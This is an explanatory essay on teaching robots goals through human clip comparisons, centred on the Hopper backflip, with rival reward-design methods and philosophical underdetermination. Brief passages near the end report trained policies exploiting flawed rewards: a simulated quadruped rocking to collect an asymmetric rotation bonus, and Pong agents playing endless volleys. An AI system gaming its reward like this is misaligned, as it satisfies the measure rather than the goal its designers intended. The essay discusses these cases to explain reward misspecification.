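The evaluator could have given each clip a score instead. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them consistently, especially for the simulated robots and for new behaviours such as the backflip. We would expect this if the evaluator can recognise a better attempt but has no fixed scale in mind. They might give a clumsy half-turn 7 out of 10 at the start of training and 2 out of 10 an hour later, but both times they would judge it better than lying on the floor.

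The team also found that comparisons have an advantage that doesn't depend on human evaluators. They ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see how much it contributes. A program replaced the human evaluator and gave feedback based on the known reward function of a standard task. In one version, it gave the reward model the exact total reward for each clip. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than only indicating which of two clips was better, even though an exact total contains more information.

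The team suggested that rewards on these tasks vary widely in size, which makes the exact numbers hard to predict, and that it is easier to predict only which clip wins. In the Atari games, where the team reduced each reward to little more than whether it was positive or negative, neither approach was consistently better. No people took part in these experiments, so they don't test whether people find comparing clips easier than scoring them. The paper's only evidence on that is the team's own experience.

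Clips can show what a single frame leaves ambiguous. A still picture of Hopper upside down in the air could come from a good backflip or a bad fall, and only the next half-second shows which. In the ablations, robots that learned from single moments would have needed significantly more comparisons to do as well as those that learned from clips. The program making these comparisons knew the exact reward for every moment, so ambiguous pictures can't explain the difference. This suggests that comparing clips gives the reward model more information even when the evaluator can judge a single moment perfectly.

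Longer clips were more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame, so the best length depended on how long people took to judge them. Evaluators needed some time to understand even a short clip. Beyond a certain length, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the clip. The team tried to use the shortest clips in that proportional range, since cutting them further would have saved almost no time and lost useful footage.

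Clips this short also limit what the evaluator has to think about. The written instructions told hired evaluators to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the robot or the game had got into its situation. Evaluators didn't have to work out whether a crouch would lead to a jump three seconds later, because reinforcement learning deals with delayed rewards. But some events make no sense in a clip of under two seconds, and this may have caused one of the method's clearest failures.

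### Tests against a known reward

To measure how well the method worked, the team used tasks that already had a reward function, hid it from the learning system and scored the results with it. Eight of these tasks involved simulated robots, with goals such as running, swimming or balancing a pole. With 700 answers from people, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained directly on the hidden reward function. Depending on the task, a person's answer was between half as useful and just as useful as one from a program that always followed the reward function.

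Robots trained on 1,400 of the program's answers did slightly better than robots trained on the reward function itself. This surprised the team, who suggested that the reward model gives some reward to any behaviour that usually leads to more reward, so the robot is rewarded earlier. The published version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* adds that the cause may be less interesting, such as small changes in the relative scale of the rewards.

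People did significantly better than the program on one task, which was judging Ant, a robot that was supposed to move to the right. Their instructions told them to look first at whether the robot was standing upright, and this helped it learn. The original reward function also had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. Some of people's advantage therefore came from how the instructions were written.

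The results on seven Atari games were more mixed. The system saw only the screen, and people answered 5,500 questions about each game. On most games, training on their answers worked as well as training on the same number of answers from the program, or slightly worse. Often it worked about as well as training on 40% fewer of the program's answers. The team suspected that people made mistakes, that different people judged the same game differently, and that they answered at an uneven rate, so too many comparisons covered the same few situations.

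In Enduro, a racing game, the system that learned from human judgement beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's own score. An algorithm that starts by driving at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from, whereas people tended to reward any progress towards passing one. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level with human answers, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Breakout and Space Invaders, it improved a good deal with the program's answers but never matched a system trained on the score.

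The human labour was cheap. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further was already becoming less worthwhile.

The measurements are less precise than they appear. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five, and the team found that learned rewards made training less stable. One of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the eight robot tasks because time was short.

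### Hidden clues about the goal

These tests are only informative if the system learned the goal from the evaluator, but the standard simulations also reveal it. Many of them end an attempt as soon as the robot falls over. If the reward model gives every moment a small positive reward, a robot that falls loses all the reward it could have collected afterwards. It will therefore learn to stay upright even if no evaluator has ever preferred an upright robot.

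The team removed these endings. A robot that fell over carried on from the floor. The hidden reward function included a penalty for falling, but the system could learn about it only through comparisons. In the Atari games, the team stopped telling the system when it had lost a life. They also blacked out the on-screen score, the speedometer in Enduro, and the count of enemy ships in another game.

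The team also helped the evaluators by dropping the standard reward functions' penalty for driving joints too hard, because a person watching a video can't see how much force a motor is using. This was a reasonable way to test whether people can convey what they see, but it means the good results come from tasks that left out something the evaluators would have missed. A factory that wanted its robots to save energy could not rely on people watching clips.

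### Behaviour with no reward function

The benchmark results show that the method can convey a person's goal to a machine, but the people in those tests followed a written rule, so they didn't have to rely on judgement they couldn't put into words. For Hopper's standard task, the rule was to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right or, if both had moved about equally far, the one whose centre was higher. Somebody had in effect already written this rule as a formula, which would take a programmer only a few minutes.

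The more relevant evidence comes from three behaviours for which the simulations had no reward function. Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, or under four seconds each. Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot that normally runs on two legs, learned to move forward on one from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. In Enduro, the system learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars instead of overtaking them. It stayed almost exactly even with them for much of the time, though changes in the background confused it. The team used the training settings from the standard tasks for all three, which matters because researchers can often get one impressive result by adjusting an algorithm until it works.

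The evidence that the method worked is much weaker here than on the benchmarks. The researchers themselves judged the clips for all three behaviours. They knew how the algorithm worked and probably had a good idea of which choices would help it. The experiments with hired evaluators make it plausible that other people could have done the same, since most of those evaluators knew nothing about the algorithm. However, they were following written rules for simpler goals.

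There was also no independent measure of success. The team watched the results and published videos, but did not report how often the robot landed its backflip or how many training runs produced one. It's hard to see what else they could have done without a reward function, and the video clearly shows a backflip. But the evaluator also chose the clips by watching them, so watching the result can't reveal a fault that people tend to miss. Gandhi and colleagues later succeeded with comparisons alone, which at least suggests that the original result was not a fluke.

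The evaluators also all knew, before they saw any clips, that they were looking for a backflip, and their 900 comparisons conveyed that goal to the robot. An evaluator told only to choose the better clip might have preferred a graceful hop. The paper describes starting from a goal "expressed in natural language" and asking a person to judge how well the robot fulfils it. Thurstone had similarly insisted in 1927 that somebody has to specify what people are comparing before they can compare specimens.

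Researchers later used the same method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train language models, with people comparing written answers instead of video clips. The method became a standard part of training these models. Hamilton and colleagues list language models among the uses of the Bradley-Terry formula, alongside chess and wine tasting.

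## Whether the backflip could have been written down or named

The researchers who taught Hopper to backflip by comparing clips also wrote a formula for a backflip, which OpenAI published in a footnote to its announcement. They wrote it in two hours, and a robot trained on it learned to backflip. The backflip therefore had a written specification from the start, although it is the standard example of a task that people can judge but not specify.

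### The hand-written formula

At each moment, Hopper's simulator outputs eleven numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six speeds. The formula combines six of these with the commands to the three motors:

reward = *r* × (1 + 0.3*h* + 0.1*m* + 0.05*s*)

Here *r* is how fast the torso is rotating backwards, in radians per second (a full turn is about 6.28 radians), *h* is the height of the torso in metres, and *s* is how fast the robot is moving backwards, in metres per second. To get *m*, the program multiplies each motor's command by the speed of its joint and adds up the three results. *m* is positive when the motors mostly push the joints the way they are already moving, and negative when they mostly push against that motion.

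Suppose Hopper's torso is 1.5 metres up and rotating backwards at 5 radians per second, while the robot moves backwards at 1 metre per second and *m* is 4. The reward is 5 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.4 + 0.05) = 9.5. If the torso were rotating forwards at the same speed and nothing else changed, the reward would be −9.5.

The formula has no term for landing and multiplies everything by *r*, so a robot that isn't rotating gets zero, whether it has just landed perfectly or is lying on its head. Height increases the reward, but less than one might expect. A torso rotating at the same speed only 0.3 metres up, with the motors idle and no backward drift, would still earn 5 × 1.09, or 5.45.

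Landing matters indirectly, because a robot on its back can't easily jump again and would miss the reward for the next flip. But the formula doesn't reward the robot for stopping after one. If the reward were just *r*, the total for an attempt would depend only on the angle the robot had turned through, so two flips would earn twice as much as one.

OpenAI judged that the hand-written formula succeeded but produced a backflip "a lot less elegant" than the one trained from human comparisons, which took under an hour of a person's time. The formula has no term for posture or smoothness, and *m* may even encourage thrashing, since a robot already rotating backwards gets more reward for driving its joints hard. However, the evidence for the difference is one pair of animations, judged by people who had developed the comparison method. Two hours is also not very long to spend on a formula.

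A formula like this probably depends on judgement too, since people would probably have to watch the robot and adjust the weights to arrive at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were less than optimal. Someone who works this way has to recognise bad behaviour and then guess which term caused it, whereas someone comparing clips doesn't have to make that guess.

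### A formula with a landing

In *Stage-Wise Reward Shaping for Acrobatic Robots*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) got a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, to do a backflip using only hand-written rewards and limits. They pointed out that a single formula has to balance jumping against landing, and that the right balance changes partway through, so they divided the backflip into five stages (stand, sit, jump, air and land) and wrote separate formulas for each.

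Simple measurements determine when the robot moves from one stage to the next. The robot starts to sit on command. The jump stage begins when its body drops below 25 centimetres, the air stage when all four feet are off the ground, and the landing stage when at least one foot touches down.

During the jump and air stages, the robot earns reward for rotating backwards and gaining height, and loses it for tilting sideways. During the landing stage, it loses reward for moving, for leaning, and for holding its body above or below a height of 35 centimetres. The formulas for landing are the same as those for standing.

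Two more terms apply throughout. One penalises effort, measured by the squares of the motors' torques, and the other penalises joint positions that differ from the default. The team called the second term "style" and included both to keep the movement natural. They are a crude substitute for elegance, but OpenAI's formula had nothing like them.

The team also set limits on what the robot could do, separate from the rewards. The robot's body may touch the ground only about 2.5% of the time, and the robot is penalised if its rear feet leave the ground before its front feet. Other limits cover joint positions, speeds and torques.

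This is strong evidence against the claim that only judgement can specify a backflip. The team needed expertise to turn an everyday description into measurements, and also for the training, since the existing algorithms they tried for comparison did not complete the tasks.

The real robot also didn't need sensors for everything in the formulas. In simulation, the team first trained a "teacher" policy with access to information a real robot lacks, then trained a "student" policy to do the same using the robot's own sensors. This works when engineers can simulate everything the reward depends on, which would be harder if the goal were a clean table.

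### How gymnastics judges mark a somersault

Gymnastics has official rules for marking a backward somersault. The International Gymnastics Federation's rulebook, the Code of Points, classifies somersaults by features such as body shape (tucked, piked or stretched) and the number of twists, and gives each version a difficulty value. Judges mark execution separately, starting from 10 and taking off 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 for a small, medium or large fault, and a full point for a fall.

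Some faults involve angles or distances, such as the size of a step on landing, and a computer could check them if it had the positions of the gymnast's limbs. Fujitsu has developed a system with the federation that tracks a gymnast's joints in three dimensions. The federation introduced it at the 2019 world championships and had extended it to all ten apparatus by the 2023 championships. The system supported human judges, who still gave the marks. Those judges don't always agree on how serious a fault is. Several mark execution independently, and the highest and lowest marks don't count.

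These rules would make a poor reward function for a beginner. A robot that flops about would fall on every attempt and get much the same mark each time, so the learning algorithm would get no signal about which attempts were closer to a somersault. A person comparing two clips could still pick the closer one. The Code of Points also identifies skills by name and with small drawings, for readers who already know what a somersault looks like, and it specifies the marking much more precisely than the movement itself.

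### When non-experts write the reward

Experts wrote both backflip formulas, but non-experts may be better at writing rewards than researchers tend to assume. For *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) recruited 30 people online, 21 of whom had never taken a course in AI. Half of them watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger, then specified in two ways the behaviour they had seen.

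To specify a goal, they ticked the facts that should be true at the end, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". To specify a reward, they filled in a table with points for taking a certain action while a certain fact was true. A program worked out which behaviour would earn the most points, and the researchers checked whether that behaviour matched the video.

Participants got 47% of the rewards right but only 18% of the goals, although the researchers had expected goals to be easier. The most common mistake with goals was including facts that were true only along the way. The robot held the suitcase in the middle of the video but had put it down by the end, so a goal that included holding it was impossible to achieve. People described the steps they had watched, which fit more easily into a table of points than into a list of facts about the end.

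In a follow-up with five people, the videos marked when a fact stopped being true. Participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. In another follow-up, 15 people gave points for facts alone, without actions, and got 10 of 15 right with each method. So the two methods did about equally well once the videos were clearer, and the large gap in the main study was probably due more to the videos than to rewards.

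The other half of the original 30 did the reverse task, picking which of three videos matched a given specification. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards.

Writing rewards was harder work, though. In the main study, people took an average of 149 seconds, compared with 82 for goals, and rated the workload at 12.7 out of 20, compared with 9.4. Most of them found goals easier. Although they did as well with rewards as with goals, they were still wrong about more than half of the rewards in that study.

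The tasks were also very simple, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. Each had six or seven facts and four or five actions, and every action had a predictable result. More importantly for the backflip, the researchers supplied facts such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" in a form the program could already check. If participants could tick a box for "the robot has turned over backwards once", they would find a backflip easy to specify too. Most of the work in the backflip formulas went into defining an equivalent fact that a program could check.

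A goal that lists facts about the final state could not specify a backflip unless one of those facts recorded what had happened earlier. The robot is standing both before and after the flip, so a description of its final position would also fit a robot that never moved. A reward function can give credit for the rotation in between.

Rani and colleagues offer a general proof that rewards can handle some behaviour that goals can't, such as taking an unnecessary detour. However, their proof sets every reward to zero, so the detour is optimal only because all behaviour is equally good. This satisfies their definition of a correct reward, but nobody could use it to get a robot to take the detour.

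### Reward code from a language model

A language model can do much of the work of writing the formula. Ma and colleagues' system, Eureka, gives GPT-4 a description of the task in words and the simulator's source code, which shows which quantities it can use. GPT-4 writes 16 different reward functions in code. Eureka trains a policy on each, scores the results, and gives GPT-4 the best reward function with a summary of how each term changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions, and this continues for five rounds.

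The team tested this on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot and reported that Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by experts on 83% of them. That figure seems to include some ties, since in the detailed results, Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. The result is still impressive, because the experts had designed the tasks and the training settings were already tuned to their rewards. Eureka also got a simulated hand to spin a pen, which the team said nobody had managed with hand-written rewards.

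People had written a score for every task, however, so GPT-4 did not have to work out what counted as success. Eureka used these scores to choose between reward functions. On the 20 two-handed tasks, the score only recorded whether the robot had succeeded. Such a score can be easy to write when the task is to turn a cup by 180 degrees. For an elegant backflip, somebody would have to write a test for elegance or watch the results. Ma and colleagues also tried something like the second option, and found that GPT-4 could use people's written comments to improve its rewards.

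In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) use no score while the language model writes the reward. Their system, L2HR, produces two kinds of reward from a person's description of how the robot should behave. One concerns which subtask to do next, given the last one, and the other concerns how to carry out the current subtask.

They prove that this can express more than an ordinary reward, which depends only on the present situation and action. An ordinary reward for Hopper can't distinguish a robot standing before its flip from one standing after it, unless the situation includes a record of what has happened. Kim and colleagues solved the same problem by hand with their five stages.

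In experiments, agents trained on these rewards completed their tasks and followed people's instructions more closely. But L2HR assumes that somebody has already supplied rewards for completing the whole task and each subtask. The language model adds a person's preferences about how to do a task whose completion the system can already detect.

### A language model as the evaluator

A language model can also make the comparisons. In *LAPP* (2025), Jian, Wei and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, to train a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. In their instructions, they mentioned the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues and told the model to take the role of the humans.

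The language model compared numerical records of the robot's motion over 24 moments rather than video clips. The records gave the body's velocity, rotation speed, height and tilt, and which feet were touching the ground. The team chose numbers because they found that models such as GPT-4o were slow and expensive to use with video and missed fine detail. The language model judged five pairs at a time, with the same four options as Hopper's evaluator, though its instructions discouraged it from calling a pair tied or incomparable.

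The reward model learned from these answers in much the same way as Hopper's, using the Bradley-Terry formula with an allowance for mistakes. The team assumed, rather than measured, that 15% of the language model's answers were random, compared with 10% for people in 2017. This allowance lowers a probability of 0.731 to 0.696, instead of 0.708 for Hopper.

For the backflip, the reward model took in up to eight successive moments at once, whereas Hopper's scored each moment separately. The team also retrained it regularly on recent attempts so it could keep up as the robot improved. A full training run cost about $3 in language model fees.

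The learned reward did not train the robot alone. The robot's total reward at each moment was

total = 50 × learned reward + hand-written reward

where the weight of 50 stopped the large numbers in the hand-written part from drowning out the learned part. The hand-written part had 13 terms, including rewards for backward rotation and height and a penalty of 20 whenever the torso hit the ground. The robot also had some help with practice. The team first trained it to jump straight up, started some attempts with the robot already in the air at a random angle, and made it lighter during training. They restored its normal weight for the test.

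With all this, the robot turned a full 360 degrees and landed safely. The team also tried four alternatives with the same help.

| Training method | Backward rotation |
|---|---|
| Hand-written and learned reward together | 360° |
| Hand-written reward alone | 49.0° |
| Reward code from Eureka, using GPT-4o | 52.8° |
| Both rewards, but a simpler reward model that scored single moments | 57.2° |
| Both rewards, but comparisons drawn from the whole of training | 39.6° |

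The comparisons helped, since the hand-written reward failed without them. But they also failed when the team changed the reward model or used older attempts, so the result depended on more than the language model's ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one. All of the backflips were in simulation, though the team did put other skills, such as climbing stairs, on a real robot.

The hand-written reward may also have been a weak baseline. One of its terms gives 1 point for each radian per second of backward rotation but subtracts only 0.1 for the same forward rotation. A robot that rocks back and forth at 3 radians per second gains 3 points at each moment on the way back and loses only 0.3 on the way forward. Another term has the same imbalance, with weights of 20 and 2. In OpenAI's formula for Hopper, the gains and losses from rocking would roughly cancel out. Jian and colleagues report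 that the robot trained only on the hand-written reward learned to jump and rock its body up and down, which is what this imbalance would encourage.

### Whether other methods could have done it

Kim and colleagues used manually designed rewards to get a real four-legged robot to backflip. Jian and colleagues cite this earlier work, which contradicts the claim in their summary that a four-legged backflip is "beyond the current reach of manually designed or LLM-generated reward functions". Later in the paper, they acknowledge that Kim and colleagues' method "solves the quadruped backflip", but object that it takes a lot of expertise to define the stages and adjust the rewards for each robot.

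By the end, they make the narrower claim that theirs is the first success "under a basic RL setting", with only simple warm-up steps. That may be true, but it is a claim about convenience, and even the convenience is debatable given the 13-term reward, another 12-term reward for jumping, the practice in mid-air and the temporary weight loss. Kim and colleagues needed five rewards and five limits for each of five stages, though many of these rewards and limits stayed the same from one stage to the next. Neither paper reports how many hours of human work its backflip took, so it's hard to say which was easier.

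Language models may still be able to write a reward for a backflip, even though Eureka failed. That attempt used one method and a 2024 model, and language models have become much better at writing code since then.

### Whether the word was enough

The team gave GPT-4o mini six written criteria for judging the backflips, so it did not rely only on its knowledge of the word. The robot should rotate backwards, its pitch angle should keep decreasing, and it should jump high. It should not roll or turn to the side, tilt sideways, or drift sideways. The instructions also explained which number measured each criterion and that a negative pitch rate was good. People had again translated the task into measurements, although this time they could do it in sentences and let the model weigh the criteria.

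None of the six criteria mentions landing, yet the robot landed safely. The word "backflip" may have led the language model to pick records that ended with feet on the ground. Or the hand-written reward's penalty for hitting the ground with the torso may have been enough. Repeating the experiment without that penalty would help to tell these explanations apart, and deleting the six criteria would test whether the name alone was enough.

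The team's walking experiments are better evidence that a language model can convey how people want something done. The robot took 4.54 steps a second with instructions to prefer quick steps, 1.67 with instructions to prefer slow ones, and 2.78 with only the hand-written reward. But the instructions also explained how to read the stepping rate from the record of foot contacts.

### Models that judge video

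Someone who wants to specify a task only by name needs an evaluator that can match the name to the robot's behaviour without being told which measurements to use. A vision-language model is a natural candidate because it learns from large amounts of images and text, so it can estimate how well a video fits a sentence such as "the robot does a backflip". A learning algorithm can then use that estimate as a reward. This also avoids relying on exact measurements, which reward code usually needs and which a simulator provides but a real robot often can't.

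Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) note in *ROBOMETER* that general-purpose vision-language models often give noisy or inconsistent rewards when researchers use them like this without further training. Small models trained for a single task rely too much on how that task happens to look. Robometer is their attempt to train one evaluator for many tasks. They started with a vision-language model of about four billion parameters and trained it on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot.

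Robometer takes an instruction and a video, and estimates at each frame how much of the task the robot has completed. For successful recordings, the training target rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the middle of the video counts as half done. That doesn't work for failures, where a robot might almost grasp a cup and then knock it over. Liang and colleagues therefore also train the model to predict which of two videos better fits the instruction.

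They produce these comparisons without asking people to judge any pairs. Some pairs set a success against a failure at the same task. Others show two different tasks, and the video that matches the instruction is preferred. In a third kind, the program plays part of a successful recording in reverse, which teaches the model that undoing progress is bad. This method would suit a backflip well, since a backflip played in reverse looks like a forward somersault.

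On new scenes, the model was 32% better than earlier models at distinguishing successes from poorer attempts. Real robots trained with it, or on data it had filtered, succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative, depending on how it was used.

These tasks involved handling objects. An object usually stays where the robot put it, so a few frames are enough to show whether a cup is on the shelf. Robometer compares videos using eight frames from each. A somersault takes less than a second, so eight frames spread over a longer video could easily miss it. Researchers could use more frames or shorter clips, but good results with objects don't establish that such a model would recognise a backflip.

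### Naming and defining

Naming a task picks out a concept the listener already has, while defining it gives conditions the listener could apply without that concept. OpenAI's formula is not a very good definition, but it is one in this sense, because a program with no concept of a backflip can still calculate the reward. The word "backflip" is enough for most people to understand the task, but such a program could not use it.

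Each comparison between two clips conveys at most about one bit of information, so Hopper's evaluator conveyed no more than about 900 bits. Picking one word out of a vocabulary of 50,000 takes fewer than 16 bits. A name can be this short only because the listener has already learned, from earlier examples and explanations, what it applies to.

The speaker doesn't need to know as much as the listener. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He argued that the two words still meant different things when he used them, because he was relying on the usage of people who could tell the trees apart. Likewise, someone who asks a robot for a "double pike" may have only a vague idea of what it involves and still get one if the evaluator knows better. With a formula or a set of comparisons, they could convey only what they knew.

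Hopper's evaluators also relied on the name "backflip". The task had a name, but the robot's learning system could not use words, so the evaluators had to make 900 comparisons. If a model that has learned the word evaluates the robot instead, people no longer have to make those comparisons. But the model learned the word largely from captions, descriptions and instructions that people wrote, so its evaluations still depend partly on their judgements about what to call a backflip.

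A name is not enough when people want something more specific than it conveys. "Backflip" covers tucked and stretched somersaults, and good and clumsy ones. Adding "elegant" helps only if the model applies the word much as the person asking would. They may be able to check this by watching the robot, but not by rereading the instruction. If they dislike the result but can't say what is wrong, they can still pick out the attempts that come closer to what they want.

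## What a limited number of judgements leaves open

Any finite set of judgements fits many different goals. For example, an evaluator who prefers a clip of a backflip to a clip of a fall may care about the rotation, the height, the landing or all of these, and would make the same choice in each case. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, and they studied it in language and science long before it arose in training robots.

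### Nuts, rabbits and emeralds

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagined someone pointing at two nuts and saying "That is called 'two'". The learner might take "two" to be the name of that group of nuts. Saying "This *number* is called 'two'" helps only a learner who already knows what a number is. Choosing the better of two clips is also a kind of pointing, and it does not show which aspect of the clip made it better.

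More examples would soon clear up the confusion about the nuts, but W. V. Quine described a case in *Word and Object* (1960) where they would not. A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part" or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Anyone who points at a rabbit also points at these, so all three meanings fit every example anyone could point to, and the linguist could not rule any of them out by watching more rabbits.

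Nelson Goodman's puzzle, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), concerns rules that agree so far but will disagree later. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. Whether "green" seems simpler depends on the words a person starts with, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need to mention the date to define "green". Goodman thought people trust "green" because they have long used it in successful predictions, but a newly created neural network has no such record.

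### Four goals that fit a backflip

Suppose a learning system is trying to work out which of four goals an evaluator has:

- **Spin:** the robot spins backwards.
- **Inversion:** its head, or in Hopper's case the top of its torso, passes below its foot.
- **Jump:** it leaves the ground and lands upright.
- **Backflip:** it leaves the ground, turns all the way over backwards and lands upright.

Suppose also that the evaluator prefers a clip that meets the goal to one that doesn't, and calls any other pair a tie. The table shows what the evaluator would choose if one clip were a perfect backflip.

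| Other clip | Spin | Inversion | Jump | Backflip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying on the floor | backflip | backflip | backflip | backflip |
| Upright hop | backflip | backflip | tie | backflip |
| Forward somersault, landed upright | backflip | tie | tie | backflip |
| Backward flip that ends in a fall | tie | tie | backflip | backflip |

A thousand comparisons between a backflip and lying on the floor would not rule out any of the goals. Choosing the backflip over the forward somersault rules out inversion and jump as goals, and choosing it over the failed flip rules out spin. So two well-chosen comparisons are enough to identify the right goal.

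The judgements are enough only because the list of possible goals is so short. Another possible goal is to turn over backwards and finish upright, whether or not the robot leaves the ground. This goal gives the same answers as the backflip in every row, and the evaluator would have to see a backward roll along the floor to rule it out. Someone could then suggest another goal that differs only on clips the evaluator still hasn't seen.

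The most useful pairs also don't exist at the start of training, when the robot can only topple over. Choosing a backward topple rather than a forward one fits "spin backwards" at least as well as "do a backflip".

### How many answers it takes

A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list of candidates. Reducing 1,024 candidates to one therefore takes at least ten answers, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Mistakes raise this number. If evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, half of those answers will be right by luck, so 5% of all answers will be wrong. Each answer then conveys at most

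1 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.714 bits

where one bit is the information in a perfectly reliable answer to the best possible question. Ten bits now take about 10 / 0.714, or 14, answers on average, and more if the learner has to be almost certain.

At this rate, Hopper's 900 answers conveyed at most about 640 bits, enough to pick one goal from a list of more than 10^190. The number of possible goals is far larger. Suppose a goal could rank clips in any order. Finding the right order for 1,000 clips would take at least 8,530 perfect answers. With 900, one could settle the order of only about 150 clips, while the robot's 70 hours of practice contained 168,000 clips of 1.5 seconds each.

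Hopper could learn from 900 answers only because its learning system's assumptions had already ruled out nearly all of these orders before the evaluator gave any answers.

### Where the assumptions come from

Some of the assumptions came from the programmers' choice of inputs. Hopper's reward model took in the state of the robot's body and its motor commands, so it couldn't represent a goal that depended on anything else. For example, it couldn't learn to reward backflips until Friday and forward somersaults afterwards, because the date wasn't one of its inputs. This rules out goals that change on a certain date, as in Goodman's own example, but the model could still represent a goal that changed at a certain height or speed.

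The way the reward model scored clips excluded many more goals. It added up the rewards for each moment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* points out that this treats the evaluator as indifferent to when things happen within a clip. The researchers said other choices would have been reasonable.

The size of the network did not exclude enough goals by itself. With eleven numbers for Hopper's body and three for its motors, a network with two layers of 64 units has about 5,200 adjustable weights. The standard robot tasks needed far fewer, because their reward functions used nothing more complicated than squares and products of the inputs. A function of that kind with 14 inputs has only 119 coefficients that could be learned from comparisons. The researchers chose the larger network so that it could also learn goals like the backflip, but its size left more possibilities open.

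Regularisation compensated for the limited number of judgements by penalising large weights, which favours functions whose output changes gradually. Similar movements therefore tend to get similar rewards, so a judgement about one clip is also evidence about thousands of others.

The robot's body and the laws of physics further limit the movements it can make, which is how OpenAI's hand-written formula could produce a backflip without a term for landing.

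The same problem arises with demonstrations. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call inferring a reward function from behaviour "ill-posed" because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. They list criteria that researchers have added to choose among these functions. Each criterion is an assumption about what people are likely to want, and if somebody wants something else, more data of the same kind may not correct the assumption.

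### What unlimited comparisons could settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions would remain possible after unlimited judgements. It assumes that the evaluator follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and judges every pair many times.

If the evaluator can compare clips of any length, starting from any situation, the comparisons determine the reward for everything that can physically happen. How often the evaluator chooses each of two clips shows the difference in their total reward, and single-step clips isolate the reward for each step. Hopper's clips were all the same length, so comparing them could not set a zero point for the reward. Comparisons with an empty clip, whose total reward is zero, would set one.

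If the evaluator can compare only complete attempts, some differences are undetectable. Suppose somebody gives each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*) and, whenever the robot moves from situation *s* to situation *s*′, adds

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to its reward. Here γ is the discount, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If Φ is the robot's height, the robot earns extra reward on the way up and pays it back on the way down. Over a complete attempt, the additions cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting situation. If every start has the same Φ, no comparison will change.

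This ambiguity is harmless because these additions never change which policy is best, as Andrew Ng and others proved in earlier work. In general, ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the judgements leads to the same result in the intended use. An engineer who only wants the best policy for the environment where the judging took place can tolerate a lot of ambiguity.

An evaluator who never makes mistakes can leave a more harmful ambiguity. Their answers show that a landed flip is better than a hop and a hop is better than a fall, but not by how much. Suppose the robot can either hop safely or try a flip, which it lands half the time and otherwise falls. If a landed flip earns 3, a hop 1 and a fall 0, trying the flip averages 1.5, which is better than hopping. If a landed flip earns only 1.5, trying it averages 0.75, so the robot should hop. Both sets of rewards rank the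 outcomes in the same order, so the evaluator's answers fit either one. Thurstone avoided this problem by using inconsistent answers, but these reveal the size of a difference only if the inconsistency follows the assumed formula.

Ambiguity about the reward function can be harmless in one environment and harmful in another. Suppose 90% of jumps end in a clean landing and 10% in a stumble. A reward of 1 for either outcome averages 1 per jump, and so does a reward of 0 for a clean landing and 10 for a stumble. Demonstrations can't distinguish these reward functions, because the value of jumping is the same under both. On a slippery floor where half the jumps end in a stumble, the averages become 1 and 5, and the second reward function would strongly encourage jumping. Skalse and colleagues prove that evidence with this sort of ambiguity can leave the reward for an action completely open wherever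 its consequences have changed.

Comparisons do better here because an evaluator who sees the clips can choose a clean landing over a stumble. But comparisons provide no evidence about situations that the robot could not reach during training. If it can reach them later, its reward there depends on how the network happens to generalise.

These theorems set an upper limit on what comparisons can convey. They don't establish how much a few hundred would convey, and real evaluators don't follow the formula exactly. Skalse and colleagues identify both as problems for further work. They also suggest combining data from several environments, since different kinds of judgement collected in one environment tend to leave similar ambiguities.

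### Why judging has to continue

As a robot improves, it keeps reaching situations that nobody has judged. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", the paper that describes the backflip, also reports a test of what happens if the judging stops early. In this test, a program that knew the true reward took the place of the human evaluator. It made all its comparisons at the beginning of training, and the policy then learned from the resulting reward model.

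In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. Some of the policies trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. They played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events over and over. The program had made no mistakes about the score, so the problem was which clips it had judged.

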